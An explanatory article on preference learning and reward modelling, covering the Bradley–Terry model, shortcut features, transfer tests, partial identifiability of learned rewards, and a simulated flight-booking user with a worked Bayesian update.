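# Whether learned models identify the rule behind a person's preferences, and how transfer to unseen items tests it

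## Fitting a person's choices and finding the rule behind them

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that fits models to what people choose, rank or rate, in order to predict what they would prefer among options they have not seen yet. Music services use it to guess which song a listener will like next. Developers of language models use it to turn people's verdicts on pairs of answers into a training signal. By the 1950s, psychologists were doing something similar when they fitted equations to clinicians' judgements. A person's *rule* is whatever in them determines which option they prefer, such as a weighting of features, an ordered list of tests, or a value like fairness. Many people who build preference models hope the model has found this rule, but accurate predictions are fairly weak evidence that it has.

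### Pairs, rankings and scores

The data usually consists of *preference pairs*, each of which records two options and which one the person preferred. A single ranking can supply many pairs, so someone who ranks five flats provides ten. A developer uses this data to train a *reward model*, which gives each option a score, with higher scores for more preferred options.

To get from scores to choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, traces it to the matching of players in games, where the stronger player usually wins but not always. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

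P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a positive "strength" for each item. A's chance is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, and its score is the logarithm of its strength. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on score differences. The predictions depend only on these differences, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them, and a raw score doesn't measure how much someone likes an item in absolute terms.

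A *personalised reward model* gives scores that depend on who is asking. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses the simplest approach, fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each user.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the gap between two numbers matters, and each pair is independent of the others. Real data often violate these assumptions. When the data do follow the model, fitting recovers the true parameters, a result that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) credits to a long line of statistical work. But those parameters are scores, and the formula doesn't specify what produces them, so a flat can score highly because it is near the office or because it is cheap.

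### Hunting for a flat

Suppose a person always chooses the flat with the shorter commute. In 90% of the pairs they see, that flat is also cheaper, perhaps because the office is in an unfashionable area. A model that always predicts the cheaper flat is then tested on 1,000 new pairs from the same listings. This is an *ordinary held-out test*, a test on unseen items from the same source as the training items. The model gets 900 pairs right and misses the 100 in which the flat with the shorter commute costs more.

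A score of 0% is worse than chance, which shows that the model is following a definite rule but the wrong one. If the developer had picked pairs with equal rents instead, the same model would have scored about 50%, because it could not have used rent to choose between the flats. So the same model's "accuracy on unseen flats" could be 90%, 50% or 0%, depending on the flats.

The Bradley–Terry formula can make this mistake look reasonable. Suppose every flat is either cheap or expensive, each pair contains one of each, and the person chooses the cheap one 90% of the time. The best-fitting rent model then scores cheap flats about 2.2 points (the natural logarithm of 9) above expensive ones, which the formula converts to a 90% chance of choosing the cheap one. This matches the person's choices, so the model is perfectly calibrated. It describes a person who decides by rent and makes an error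 one time in ten. Real people do answer the same question inconsistently, so an analyst could easily mistake 90% for the highest accuracy any model could reach.

Rent is a *shortcut feature* here, a property that goes with the preferred option in the training data but is not why the person prefers it. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

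The flat-hunter's choices *identify* the commute rule if they single out that rule, or a set of rules that agree with it on every case that matters. They do this when the listings include both rent and commute and there are plenty of pairs, because commute explains every choice and rent explains only nine in ten. With ten pairs, there is a 35% chance that rent and commute never disagree, in which case the choices fit both rules equally well. If the two never disagreed in the whole market, more pairs of the same kind would not help. There are proofs that some rules stay indistinguishable however much data is collected.

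D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, where the best available predictor has to use the shortcut. The flat-hunter's case would be a structural conflict if the listings left out commute times. To tell the two apart, they retrain the model, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. If the procedure is underspecified, the retrained models do equally well on the ordinary test but differ on harder ones, whereas under a structural conflict they should all fail in the same way.

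A model may learn the wrong rule even when the data favour the right one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used artificial data with two features that differed in how well they predicted the label and how easily a network could extract them. In one setting, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The same concern applies to rent and commute time, because rent is printed on the listing while commute time has to be worked out from two addresses and a timetable. How often a model would rely on rent instead of commute time depends on how much easier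 rent is to extract.

A *transfer test* exposes the rent model. It uses unseen items chosen so that rules that agreed on the training items now give different answers. The 100 awkward pairs meet this description, but they were part of the ordinary test set, where other pairs outnumbered them nine to one. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter test designed for this purpose. In the training examples, a simulated user always prefers an option that combines one value with one surface trait, such as non-maleficence with formal language, over an option with a rival value and the opposite trait. The test then swaps the traits, so the model has to follow either the value or the style.

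### What a tester can hold out

Testers can withhold different things from training, and the choice decides which mistakes show up.

| Held out | In the flat hunt | Wrong rule this can catch | Wrong rule that can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | New flats from the same listings | Memory for particular flats | Rent |
| Combinations of features | Near-and-dear against far-and-cheap | Rent | Anything else that still goes with a short commute, such as a station next door |
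| Whole domains | Another city, or offices instead of flats | Rules tied to local names and wording | Rent, if near means cheap there too |
| People | Flat-hunters absent from training | The average taste of the training group | Rent, if the newcomers also choose by commute in the same market |
| Later dates | Listings posted after training ended | Familiarity with the item, or hindsight about what became popular | Rent, until the market changes |

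Testing whether a model generalises to new items requires test pairs made up of flats that appear in none of the training pairs. If a tester splits the pairs at random, the same flat can appear in both a training pair and a test pair, and a model that has only stored a score for each flat will seem to generalise.

Held-out combinations test most directly for a suspected shortcut. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) uses this design outside preference learning, on models that predict how objects move. Every test task combines a physical rule and a starting position that both appeared in training, but never together. The study also includes control cases in which the demonstrated rule and the more common rule produce nearly the same motion, to check that predictions don't change without reason. A flat-hunting test could likewise include some pairs where choosing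 by rent or by commute leads to the same flat.

The inference is looser when the unseen items come from whole new domains. *PersRM-R1* (2025) tests a personalised reward model on genres of writing absent from its training and takes the good results as evidence that the model learns the principles behind a person's preferences rather than the topics. The results do count against topic-matching, but a model that had learned only a surface habit the person keeps across genres would also pass the test. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) changes more. It starts from kitchen tasks, and some of its test cases keep the underlying preference but drop kitchen vocabulary entirely.

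A new setting can easily preserve the link between features that makes a person's rule hard to identify. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of tests on language models, found that almost half of the studies relied on naturally occurring differences between datasets, without splitting the data along a chosen dimension. A new city is a good test of the flat-hunter's rule only if somebody has checked what near flats cost there.

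Holding out people tests whether a model can adapt to someone new. *P-GenRM* (2026) does this with users who have short histories, but the dataset had no record of which answers those users preferred. The study therefore had three other models score the candidate answers against personalised criteria and treated their ranking as the truth. Its result measures agreement with model judges, not with the users' own choices.

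*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) gives the clearest example of how much the choice of split matters. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen language models on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and compared eight of them closely. They scored the models in nats, which measure how improbable a model made people's actual choices. On new participants in familiar experiments, the spread among the eight was 0.028 nats, meaning the best model gave the actual choices about 3% more probability than the worst. A test on new participants alone would therefore have suggested that the choice of model hardly mattered. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, the spread was 0.244 nats, or about 28% more probability.

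Checking dates can show whether a model was trained on events from after the moment it is supposed to predict. Research on recommender systems often uses a "leave-one-out" split, which hides each user's last action and trains on the rest. This can let later events into the training data, because one user's last action may be years older than another's. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, found that 77.3% of 75 recent papers used such splits, and that changing the split could change which model ranked first. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) addresses a newer version of the problem. Its base language model was trained on web text up to December 2023, and popular items appear on the web more often, so the model might predict popularity from having seen the item in training. The paper therefore splits the held-out items at that date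 and examines the later ones separately.

### Prediction, features and process

People who report a successful model tend not to distinguish three claims: that it predicts the person's choices, that it uses the same features as the person, and that it reproduces how the person decides. The rent model predicts choices fairly well but doesn't use the same features as the person. A model can also use the same features but reach its decisions by a different process.

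Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, argued that even perfect prediction of a person's judgments would not show that anyone had discovered the mental process behind them. In Hoffman's example, a judge's ratings equal X + Y, so they also equal the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, as long as the sum is positive. If X is the walk to the station and Y the train ride, a flat-hunter is very unlikely to square them, but the two formulas agree on every possible flat, so no transfer test could separate them.

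His data make it less abstract. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. A weighted sum correlated 0.948 with these ratings, higher than the 0.876 correlation between the judge's own first and second attempts. There was essentially nothing left to predict. Yet the weights the judge reported using differed from the fitted ones, most of all on three of the nine items, and the excellent fit cannot settle which set is right. A psychologist in another study described an elaborate method, with some scores mattering only at the extremes and others only in pairs. A formula built from that description correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum managed 0.91. (Hoffman was careful to call this a sample of one.)

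He also asked whether a feature that the judge ignores can get weight merely because it is correlated with one the judge uses. He showed algebraically that the ignored feature's weight is zero if both features are in the equation. But if the judge uses commute time and ignores rent, leaving commute time out of the equation shifts its weight to rent.

A tester has to change the inputs to get evidence about features. The simplest way is to raise the rent on one listing, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes. Oh and Gobet did something similar on a large scale, replacing the content of the experimental materials and feedback with placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and fell below chance. A participant's past choices alone therefore could not explain the models' accuracy, although earlier work had suggested that models of this type rely mostly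 on the sequence of those choices. Oh and Gobet still decline to treat the models as theories of how people choose.

The dispute over process has centred on Centaur, a larger language model fine-tuned on the same 160 experiments. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) accept that it predicts behaviour well but object that it proposes no mechanism. A real theory of the mind rules out some results, such as memories becoming easier to retrieve over time, whereas Centaur could probably be fitted to those too. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests whether Centaur can produce a whole run of human-like choices from scratch, which is harder than predicting someone's next choice from their actual history. On a card-sorting task outside its training, Centaur stuck with outdated rules much more than people do.

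How much of this matters depends on how the model is used. The rent model is good enough for a website that sorts next week's listings from the same market. It is unsuitable for an assistant that searches every listing and signs a lease, because the assistant will choose the cheapest flat in the region, possibly two hours from the office. Ashkinaze and colleagues imagine a patient who picks doctors because they explain things thoroughly, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that learned the specialty instead would steer the patient away from good doctors in other fields. Neither assistant needs to copy anyone's thought process. Sun argues that, for later use, a reward model only has to put the options in the right order, but an assistant's options include everything it can reach, including many that the person never compared.

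De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, thinks this gets harder as systems become able to affect more outcomes. People care about things they have never had occasion to choose, such as not having a scorpion in the bedroom, and a list of scores records what someone prefers but not why. De Font-Reaulx proposes modelling the reasons, so that a system can infer new preferences from old ones. Suppose the flat-hunter wants a short commute to be home before a child's bedtime. If the employer then lets everyone work from home, even a model that had correctly learned the commute rule will start recommending the wrong flats.

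## What comparisons can and cannot reveal in principle

More pairs are usually enough to tell a taste for low rent from a taste for short commutes, but some ambiguities remain however much data is collected. A reward is *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data can only narrow the candidates to a set of rewards that fit equally well. This can be harmless, as when the candidates differ only by a constant added to every flat's score. But sometimes rewards in the set lead to opposite recommendations, and more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

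### What unlimited comparisons pin down

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what this set contains for several kinds of data. They consider an agent that acts over many steps, such as a driver or a delivery robot. A *reward function* gives each step a number, which can depend on where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up. The value of a run is the sum of these numbers, with later steps counting for less. A person looks at two runs, or two stretches of a run, and picks the better one.

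Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on the use. Write f(R) for the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) for whatever the developer wants to compute from R, such as the best course of action. The data are good enough for that use if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In words, any two rewards that the data can't tell apart must lead to the same result.

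The table gives their findings for comparisons. "Noisy" means the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the total rewards of the two runs. "Noiseless" means the person always chooses the run with the higher total.

| Unlimited comparisons of | What they settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Any stretches, noisy | The exact reward of every step that can happen | Rewards for impossible steps |
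| Complete runs, noisy | The total for each run, up to a constant | How the total divides among the steps; steps no run can reach |
| Any stretches, noiseless | The order of the stretches | The scale at least, and in some environments much more |
| Complete runs, noiseless | The order of the runs | At least the scale, the division among steps, and unreachable steps |
| Gambles over complete runs, noiseless | The total for each run, up to scale and a constant | The scale, the division among steps, and unreachable steps |

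Comparisons between complete runs don't determine how reward is divided among the steps, because different divisions can produce the same comparisons. If a courier gained 5 points for picking up a parcel and lost them on delivery, with an adjustment for discounting, the totals for complete runs would compare exactly as before.

Comparisons reveal more about a person who sometimes makes mistakes than about one who never does. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, how often someone picks A over B shows how strongly they prefer it. A perfectly consistent person picks A every time, whether they value it one point more than B or three, so their choices reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring strength this way relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on asking each question an unlimited number of times. If people make mistakes for other reasons, such as boredom, their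 error rates no longer measure how strongly they prefer one option.

A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose among options when each has a guaranteed outcome. Any ambiguity left by most of the data sources in the study doesn't affect which policy (a plan for what to do in every situation) is best in the environment that produced the data. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't show which risks are worth taking.

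### A safe action and a risky one

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, have a small example of this. An agent makes a single decision. The safe action yields 0. The risky action yields either r_win or −10, each with a 50% chance, so on average it yields

0.5 × r_win − 5

which is above 0 only if r_win is more than 10.

Suppose a person compares the three outcomes without error, preferring winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. They would give the same answers whether r_win was 1, 9, 11 or 1,000. If the true value is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average. A learned reward with r_win = 9 reproduces every answer, but under it the risky action is worth −0.5, so playing safe looks better. Held-out comparisons of the same outcomes would show 100% accuracy, so a test has to include a gamble to reveal the mistake.

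Asking about gambles directly would determine r_win if the person valued gambles by their average reward, which many people don't. Such a person should be indifferent between the two actions at about a 48% chance of winning if r_win is 11, and at about 53% if it is 9.

Noise in the person's choices could also show whether r_win is above 10, at least in principle. If the person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, r_win is above 10 exactly when they pick winning over safety more reliably than they pick safety over losing. But with rewards this large, they would pick safety over winning about once in 60,000 tries if r_win is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9, so detecting the difference would mean repeating the same question more often than is practical.

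Knox and colleagues describe another ambiguity that remains even when choices are noisy. If an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step until it reaches the exit, the best policy is to leave quickly. Adding 2 points to every step means the agent gains a point each time, so the best policy is to wander forever. Knox and colleagues assume that people only compare stretches of equal length, in which case the change raises both totals by the same amount and every choice probability stays the same. Noisy comparisons fully identify the reward in the first row of the table because Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between stretches of different lengths, even one step against none. Asking people whether they would rather take another step or stop would distinguish the two rewards.

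### When actions start to have different consequences

A developer may also learn from what people do, without asking them to compare anything. Suppose the developer records which letting agency the flat-hunter visits but never hears what they thought of the flats. Half of one agency's flats have gardens, half have balconies, and a visit is worth 1 point on average. Garden flats could be worth 2 points and balcony flats 0, or the other way round, and the recorded visits would look the same. If the agency runs out of balcony flats, a visit is worth 2 points in the first case and 0 in the second.

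Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If some actions have different consequences in a new environment than in training, then for any average rewards one chooses for those actions in the new environment, some reward produces exactly those averages and is still indistinguishable from the true reward in training. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to how far apart such rewards can be. Even if the environments differ in only one state, a compatible reward can be as far from the true one as the paper's distance measure allows.

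In one example, an agent moves on a grid that is slippery in training. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, with equal chances. In the new environment, the grid isn't slippery and the agent always moves straight. One reward could give 1 point for each of the three moves. Another could give −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Moves to the left mirror these, with the signs reversed. In training, going right earns more than going left under both rewards, but in the new environment, going left earns more under the second.

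The theorem depends on some assumptions about the data and the reward:

- The data must stay the same when reward moves between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. This is true of optimal behaviour and of the standard models of noisily optimal behaviour. It isn't true of noisy comparisons between individual stretches, because these show people the outcomes themselves. The flat-hunter could simply compare a garden flat with a balcony flat. Comparisons still leave a gap if the new environment produces outcomes that were impossible in training.
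- The reward must be able to depend on where an action leads. If it depends only on the situation and the action, there is nothing to move around.

It is also a worst-case result, showing that a bad compatible reward exists but not how often a real algorithm would choose it. A learner biased toward simple rewards might well pick 1, 1, 1 over −1, 2, 2. Transfer would then succeed because of the learner's built-in bias rather than the data.

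Changing how much the future counts can cause the same trouble. Suppose an agent can reach its destination directly or by a detour, and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. Adding 90 points to the detour's first leg and subtracting 100 from its second leaves behaviour unchanged, because the 100 points are discounted to 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the developer then uses the altered reward with a factor of 0.8, the detour wrongly gains 90 − 80 = 10 points.

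### When people do not follow the formula

So far we have assumed that noisy choosers obey the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* drops this assumption and starts from the choice probabilities, which are how often people prefer one option to another in a given context. The formula can represent these probabilities if the winning and losing options in each pair are statistically independent. An option's score is then the natural logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers, so an option three times as common among winners scores about 1.1. If someone produced each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, which is a reason to doubt the formula but doesn't prove that it fails.

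When the formula fails, training finds the closest fit by minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so what the model learns depends partly on which pairs the developer collected.

When preferences form a cycle, the fitted scores can depend heavily on which pairs the person is asked to compare. Suppose someone picks flat A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 90% of the time, perhaps because each pair draws attention to a different feature. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the flats equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If the developer never asks the person to compare A and C, the best fit puts A about 4.4 points above C and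 predicts that the person will pick A over C 99% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal the error, because it wouldn't compare A and C either, and the model is perfectly calibrated on the other pairs.

The paper also tests the closest-fit result on artificial data. It compares choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula with choices altered to break it, designed so that both sets have the same closest fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to that fit in both cases, but the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the formula held and 6.6 when it didn't. For the altered choices, more data brought the model closer to the best Bradley–Terry approximation, which still described those choices incorrectly.

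With limited data, two further quantities matter. The *margin* is the gap between two options' true scores. *Connectivity* measures how well the collected comparisons tie together the options that the model will later have to rank. A model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so wide margins tolerate more error and good connectivity keeps the error down. If the model can represent the true scores, then with high probability its accuracy is at least

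(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × C / (k² × λ)

for any positive k. Here λ is connectivity, D is a constant, and C grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as data accumulate.

To test whether this applies to real preferences, the paper uses simple reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. It evaluates them all on UltraFeedback, which contains comparisons between answers to general instructions.

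| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Although SHP has the narrowest margin, it beats the two safety-focused datasets, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. But PKU-SafeRLHF does no worse than HH-RLHF, despite having a quarter of its connectivity and a slightly smaller margin. Four datasets can't support much more than a loose association. The test labels also came from another reward model, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model, not with people.

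### Items nobody has compared

An item that appears in no comparison is the extreme case of poor connectivity. Many Bradley–Terry models store a separate score for each item, so comparisons among other items do not affect its score. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which an uncompared item gets a score of exactly 0. This is the value the model assumes before seeing any data, so it is not evidence that the item is average.

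To predict preferences about new items, a model needs information about how they resemble old ones. Fageot and colleagues describe each item by a list of features and make its score a weighted sum of them. They can also add a penalty for giving similar items very different scores. If someone likes several videos from one channel, for example, a model with information about channels can raise its score for the next one. The comparisons don't supply this information, so the developer's choice of features determines how the model generalises.

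A model that generalises from item features can lower an item's score after a person prefers it, which Fageot and colleagues consider a bug. Suppose item a has features (1, 0), item b has (2, 0), item c has (0, 1), and all weights start at 0. When a person prefers a to b, training lowers the weight on the first feature, because b has more of it. But a has some of it too, so a's score also falls. Item a now ranks below c, which nobody has compared with anything.

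Whether this is a mistake depends on the feature. If the feature is distance from the office, preferring a flat at 1 km to one at 2 km suggests that distance is bad, and that a flat at 0 km would be better still. If it is an arbitrary number from a neural network, the drop in score is harder to justify. Fageot and colleagues prove that certain feature lists, including simple category labels, guarantee that preferring an item never lowers its score. This guarantee concerns the direction in which scores move, so a model can satisfy it and still rely on the wrong categories.

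### What people want and how they err

All the results so far assume some link between a person's reward and their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where this link is also unknown. They model a person as a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees the behaviour, p(R), and tries to infer both R and p.

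Without further assumptions, a person's choices cannot identify the rule behind their preferences. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. A flat-hunter who always chooses the shorter commute may want short commutes and choose well, or want long commutes and get it wrong every time. They may also want nothing and be following a habit, or want only to do exactly what they do. These explanations predict the same choice in every possible situation, so a model could pass every possible transfer test without settling which explanation is right.

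Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows why choosing the simplest explanation fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program contains enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The "habit" explanation adds only a few lines to that program, so it is always close to the simplest available, as is the explanation that the person wants to do whatever they do.

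Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't establish even whether they want something or want to avoid it. If every reward in the correct explanation is reversed, and the planner is instructed to reverse the rewards again before using them, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer. So "wants short commutes and chooses well" and "wants long commutes and always fails" are about equally simple explanations.

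Program length depends on the programming language, which leaves a loophole. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward, have short programs. This seems fair, since a language built to favour the right answer would already have to contain it.

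They also argue that the correct explanation is more complex than the silly ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They present this as a conjecture, with looser evidence. A full account of a person has to specify exactly how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, within and across cultures, about which choices are irrational. Their main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false, because the correct explanation would then be tied in simplicity with the silly ones and with its own mirror image.

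In practice, the problem arises in ordinary cases rather than implausible ones, such as the flat-hunter longing for a two-hour commute. Someone who always signs for the first flat they view might hate searching, or might be impatient and regret signing every time. An assistant should stop after one flat in the first case and keep looking in the second, but the record of signed leases is the same in both.

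### Adding assumptions, or more data

One reply is to make an assumption about how people err. Anyone who fits a Bradley–Terry model already does this, because the model assumes that people choose the higher-scoring option more often than not, which rules out the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair" and want to find the weakest assumptions that would be enough. But they argue that these assumptions are partly judgements about what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them.

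Skalse and Abate examine how accurate the assumption has to be for observed behaviour, using a model in which better actions are exponentially more likely. If the developer only needs the best policy for the training environment, people's errors can follow any pattern, as long as people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often. If the developer needs to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about the overall amount of noise. The model fails for both purposes if a person consistently favours a bad action, such as signing too early, so strongly that it becomes their most common action.

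Knox and colleagues instead assume that people judge decisions as well as visible rewards. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues therefore score each stretch of behaviour by its *regret*, the amount of expected future reward lost through its decisions. They prove that unlimited preferences of this kind are always enough to identify the best policies, even without noise. In the safe-or-risky case with r_win = 11, people would prefer the risky action even when it lost, which distinguishes r_win = 11 from r_win = 9.

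The regret model also predicted real people's preferences better than the usual model in a simple delivery game. But it assumes that people can recognise a good decision when they see one, which is a lot to expect. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it is also another assumption about the planner, though a better one.

Collecting other kinds of data is another option. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each resolves something the other leaves open. They suggest gathering data from several environments, because most sources from a single environment leave similar things open. Response times can also help show how strongly people prefer something. None of this removes the mirror image by itself, since an analyst still has to assume, for instance, that quick answers signal strong preferences. Asking people what they want helps in practice,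 but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### Keeping every compatible reward

A developer can also accept the ambiguity and plan for it. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that most algorithms choose an arbitrary reward from the compatible set and treat it as the truth. Their method keeps the whole set, chooses the output with the smallest worst-case error across it, and reports how large that error could be.

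In one demonstration, a simulated person called Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a road. The algorithm has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The algorithm gets six pieces of feedback, and the rewards that fit them put the answer anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. It returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the feedback isn't enough to determine which way Alice would rather steer. An ordinary algorithm would have returned a single number without showing this uncertainty.

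The same approach gives sensible advice in the safe-or-risky case. The comparisons allow any r_win above 0. If the developer also knows that r_win can't exceed 15, then playing safe forgoes at most 2.5 points on average, while taking the risk could forgo almost 5. Playing safe has the better worst case, so the approach recommends it. With no upper limit on r_win, playing safe could forgo any number of points, and the approach would recommend taking the risk instead.

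This method cannot solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If nothing is known about the planner, every reward is compatible with Alice's behaviour, and so is its negative, so the midpoint is 0 whatever she does. They cite a theorem that extends the problem to actions. For any policy an assistant follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half the most that any policy could lose under any reward. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming that Alice never prefers a run with a lower total reward and that her demonstrations fall short of the best by no more than a known amount.

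## Simulated users whose true preferences are known

Researchers can check a learned model of a real person only against what that person chooses or says, but they write the rule behind a simulated user's preferences, so they can check the model against that rule too. They can also generate as many new choices as a test needs and set how often the user makes mistakes. This removes Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since nobody has to guess whether a simulated traveller who keeps taking long flights likes them or chooses badly. Researchers have used this design with simulated deciders who allocate kidneys, and in robot tasks with irrelevant features or language models standing in for users. One of the most detailed examples is about booking flights.

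### A traveller with four hidden weights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can infer a traveller's preferences from a handful of choices. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each simulated user has a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 0 means price doesn't matter. The user multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total.

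There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. Some of them make identical choices to one another, so there are only 544 different rules. For example, a user with −1 on every feature picks the same flights as one with −0.5 on every feature.

An assistant gets five rounds with each user. In each round it sees three flights, recommends one and then finds out which one the user chose. After every round, the researchers test it on 100 new sets of three flights without giving it the answers. Guessing would score 33%. This is an ordinary held-out test, but the flights are random combinations of features, so price isn't correlated with duration the way rent was with commute time. An assistant that has learned a shortcut is therefore less likely to pass than usual.

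For comparison, Qiu and colleagues built a *Bayesian assistant*, a program that keeps a probability for each of the 624 possible users and updates them after each choice. It gets 58% of the new sets right after one round and 81% after five. It still makes errors after five rounds because many rules fit the five choices. When the researchers picked especially informative sets of flights for those rounds, its accuracy was almost perfect.

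Qiu and colleagues treat the Bayesian assistant's performance as the best any system could achieve. But the assistant recommends the flight with the highest expected score, which isn't always the one the user is most likely to choose, so another system might do slightly better.

### One update by hand

Suppose only price and duration matter, and there are four candidate users, each with probability 25%. The first set contains a cheap slow flight (price 0.2, duration 1.0), a middling one (0.5, 0.3) and an expensive fast one (0.9, 0.2). The user picks the middling flight.

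| Candidate user | Weights (price, duration) | Cheap flight | Middling flight | Fast flight | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | −1, 0 | **−0.20** | −0.50 | −0.90 | 25% | 0% |
| Mostly price | −1, −0.5 | −0.70 | **−0.65** | −1.00 | 25% | 50% |
| Mostly duration | −0.5, −1 | −1.10 | **−0.55** | −0.65 | 25% | 50% |
| Duration only | 0, −1 | −1.00 | −0.30 | **−0.20** | 25% | 0% |

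The bold scores mark the flight each candidate would have chosen. Bayes' rule gives each candidate's new probability:

new probability = (chance that this candidate makes this choice × old probability) / (overall chance of this choice)

For the "mostly price" user, that is 1 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The "price only" user would never have picked the middling flight, so the numerator is 0.

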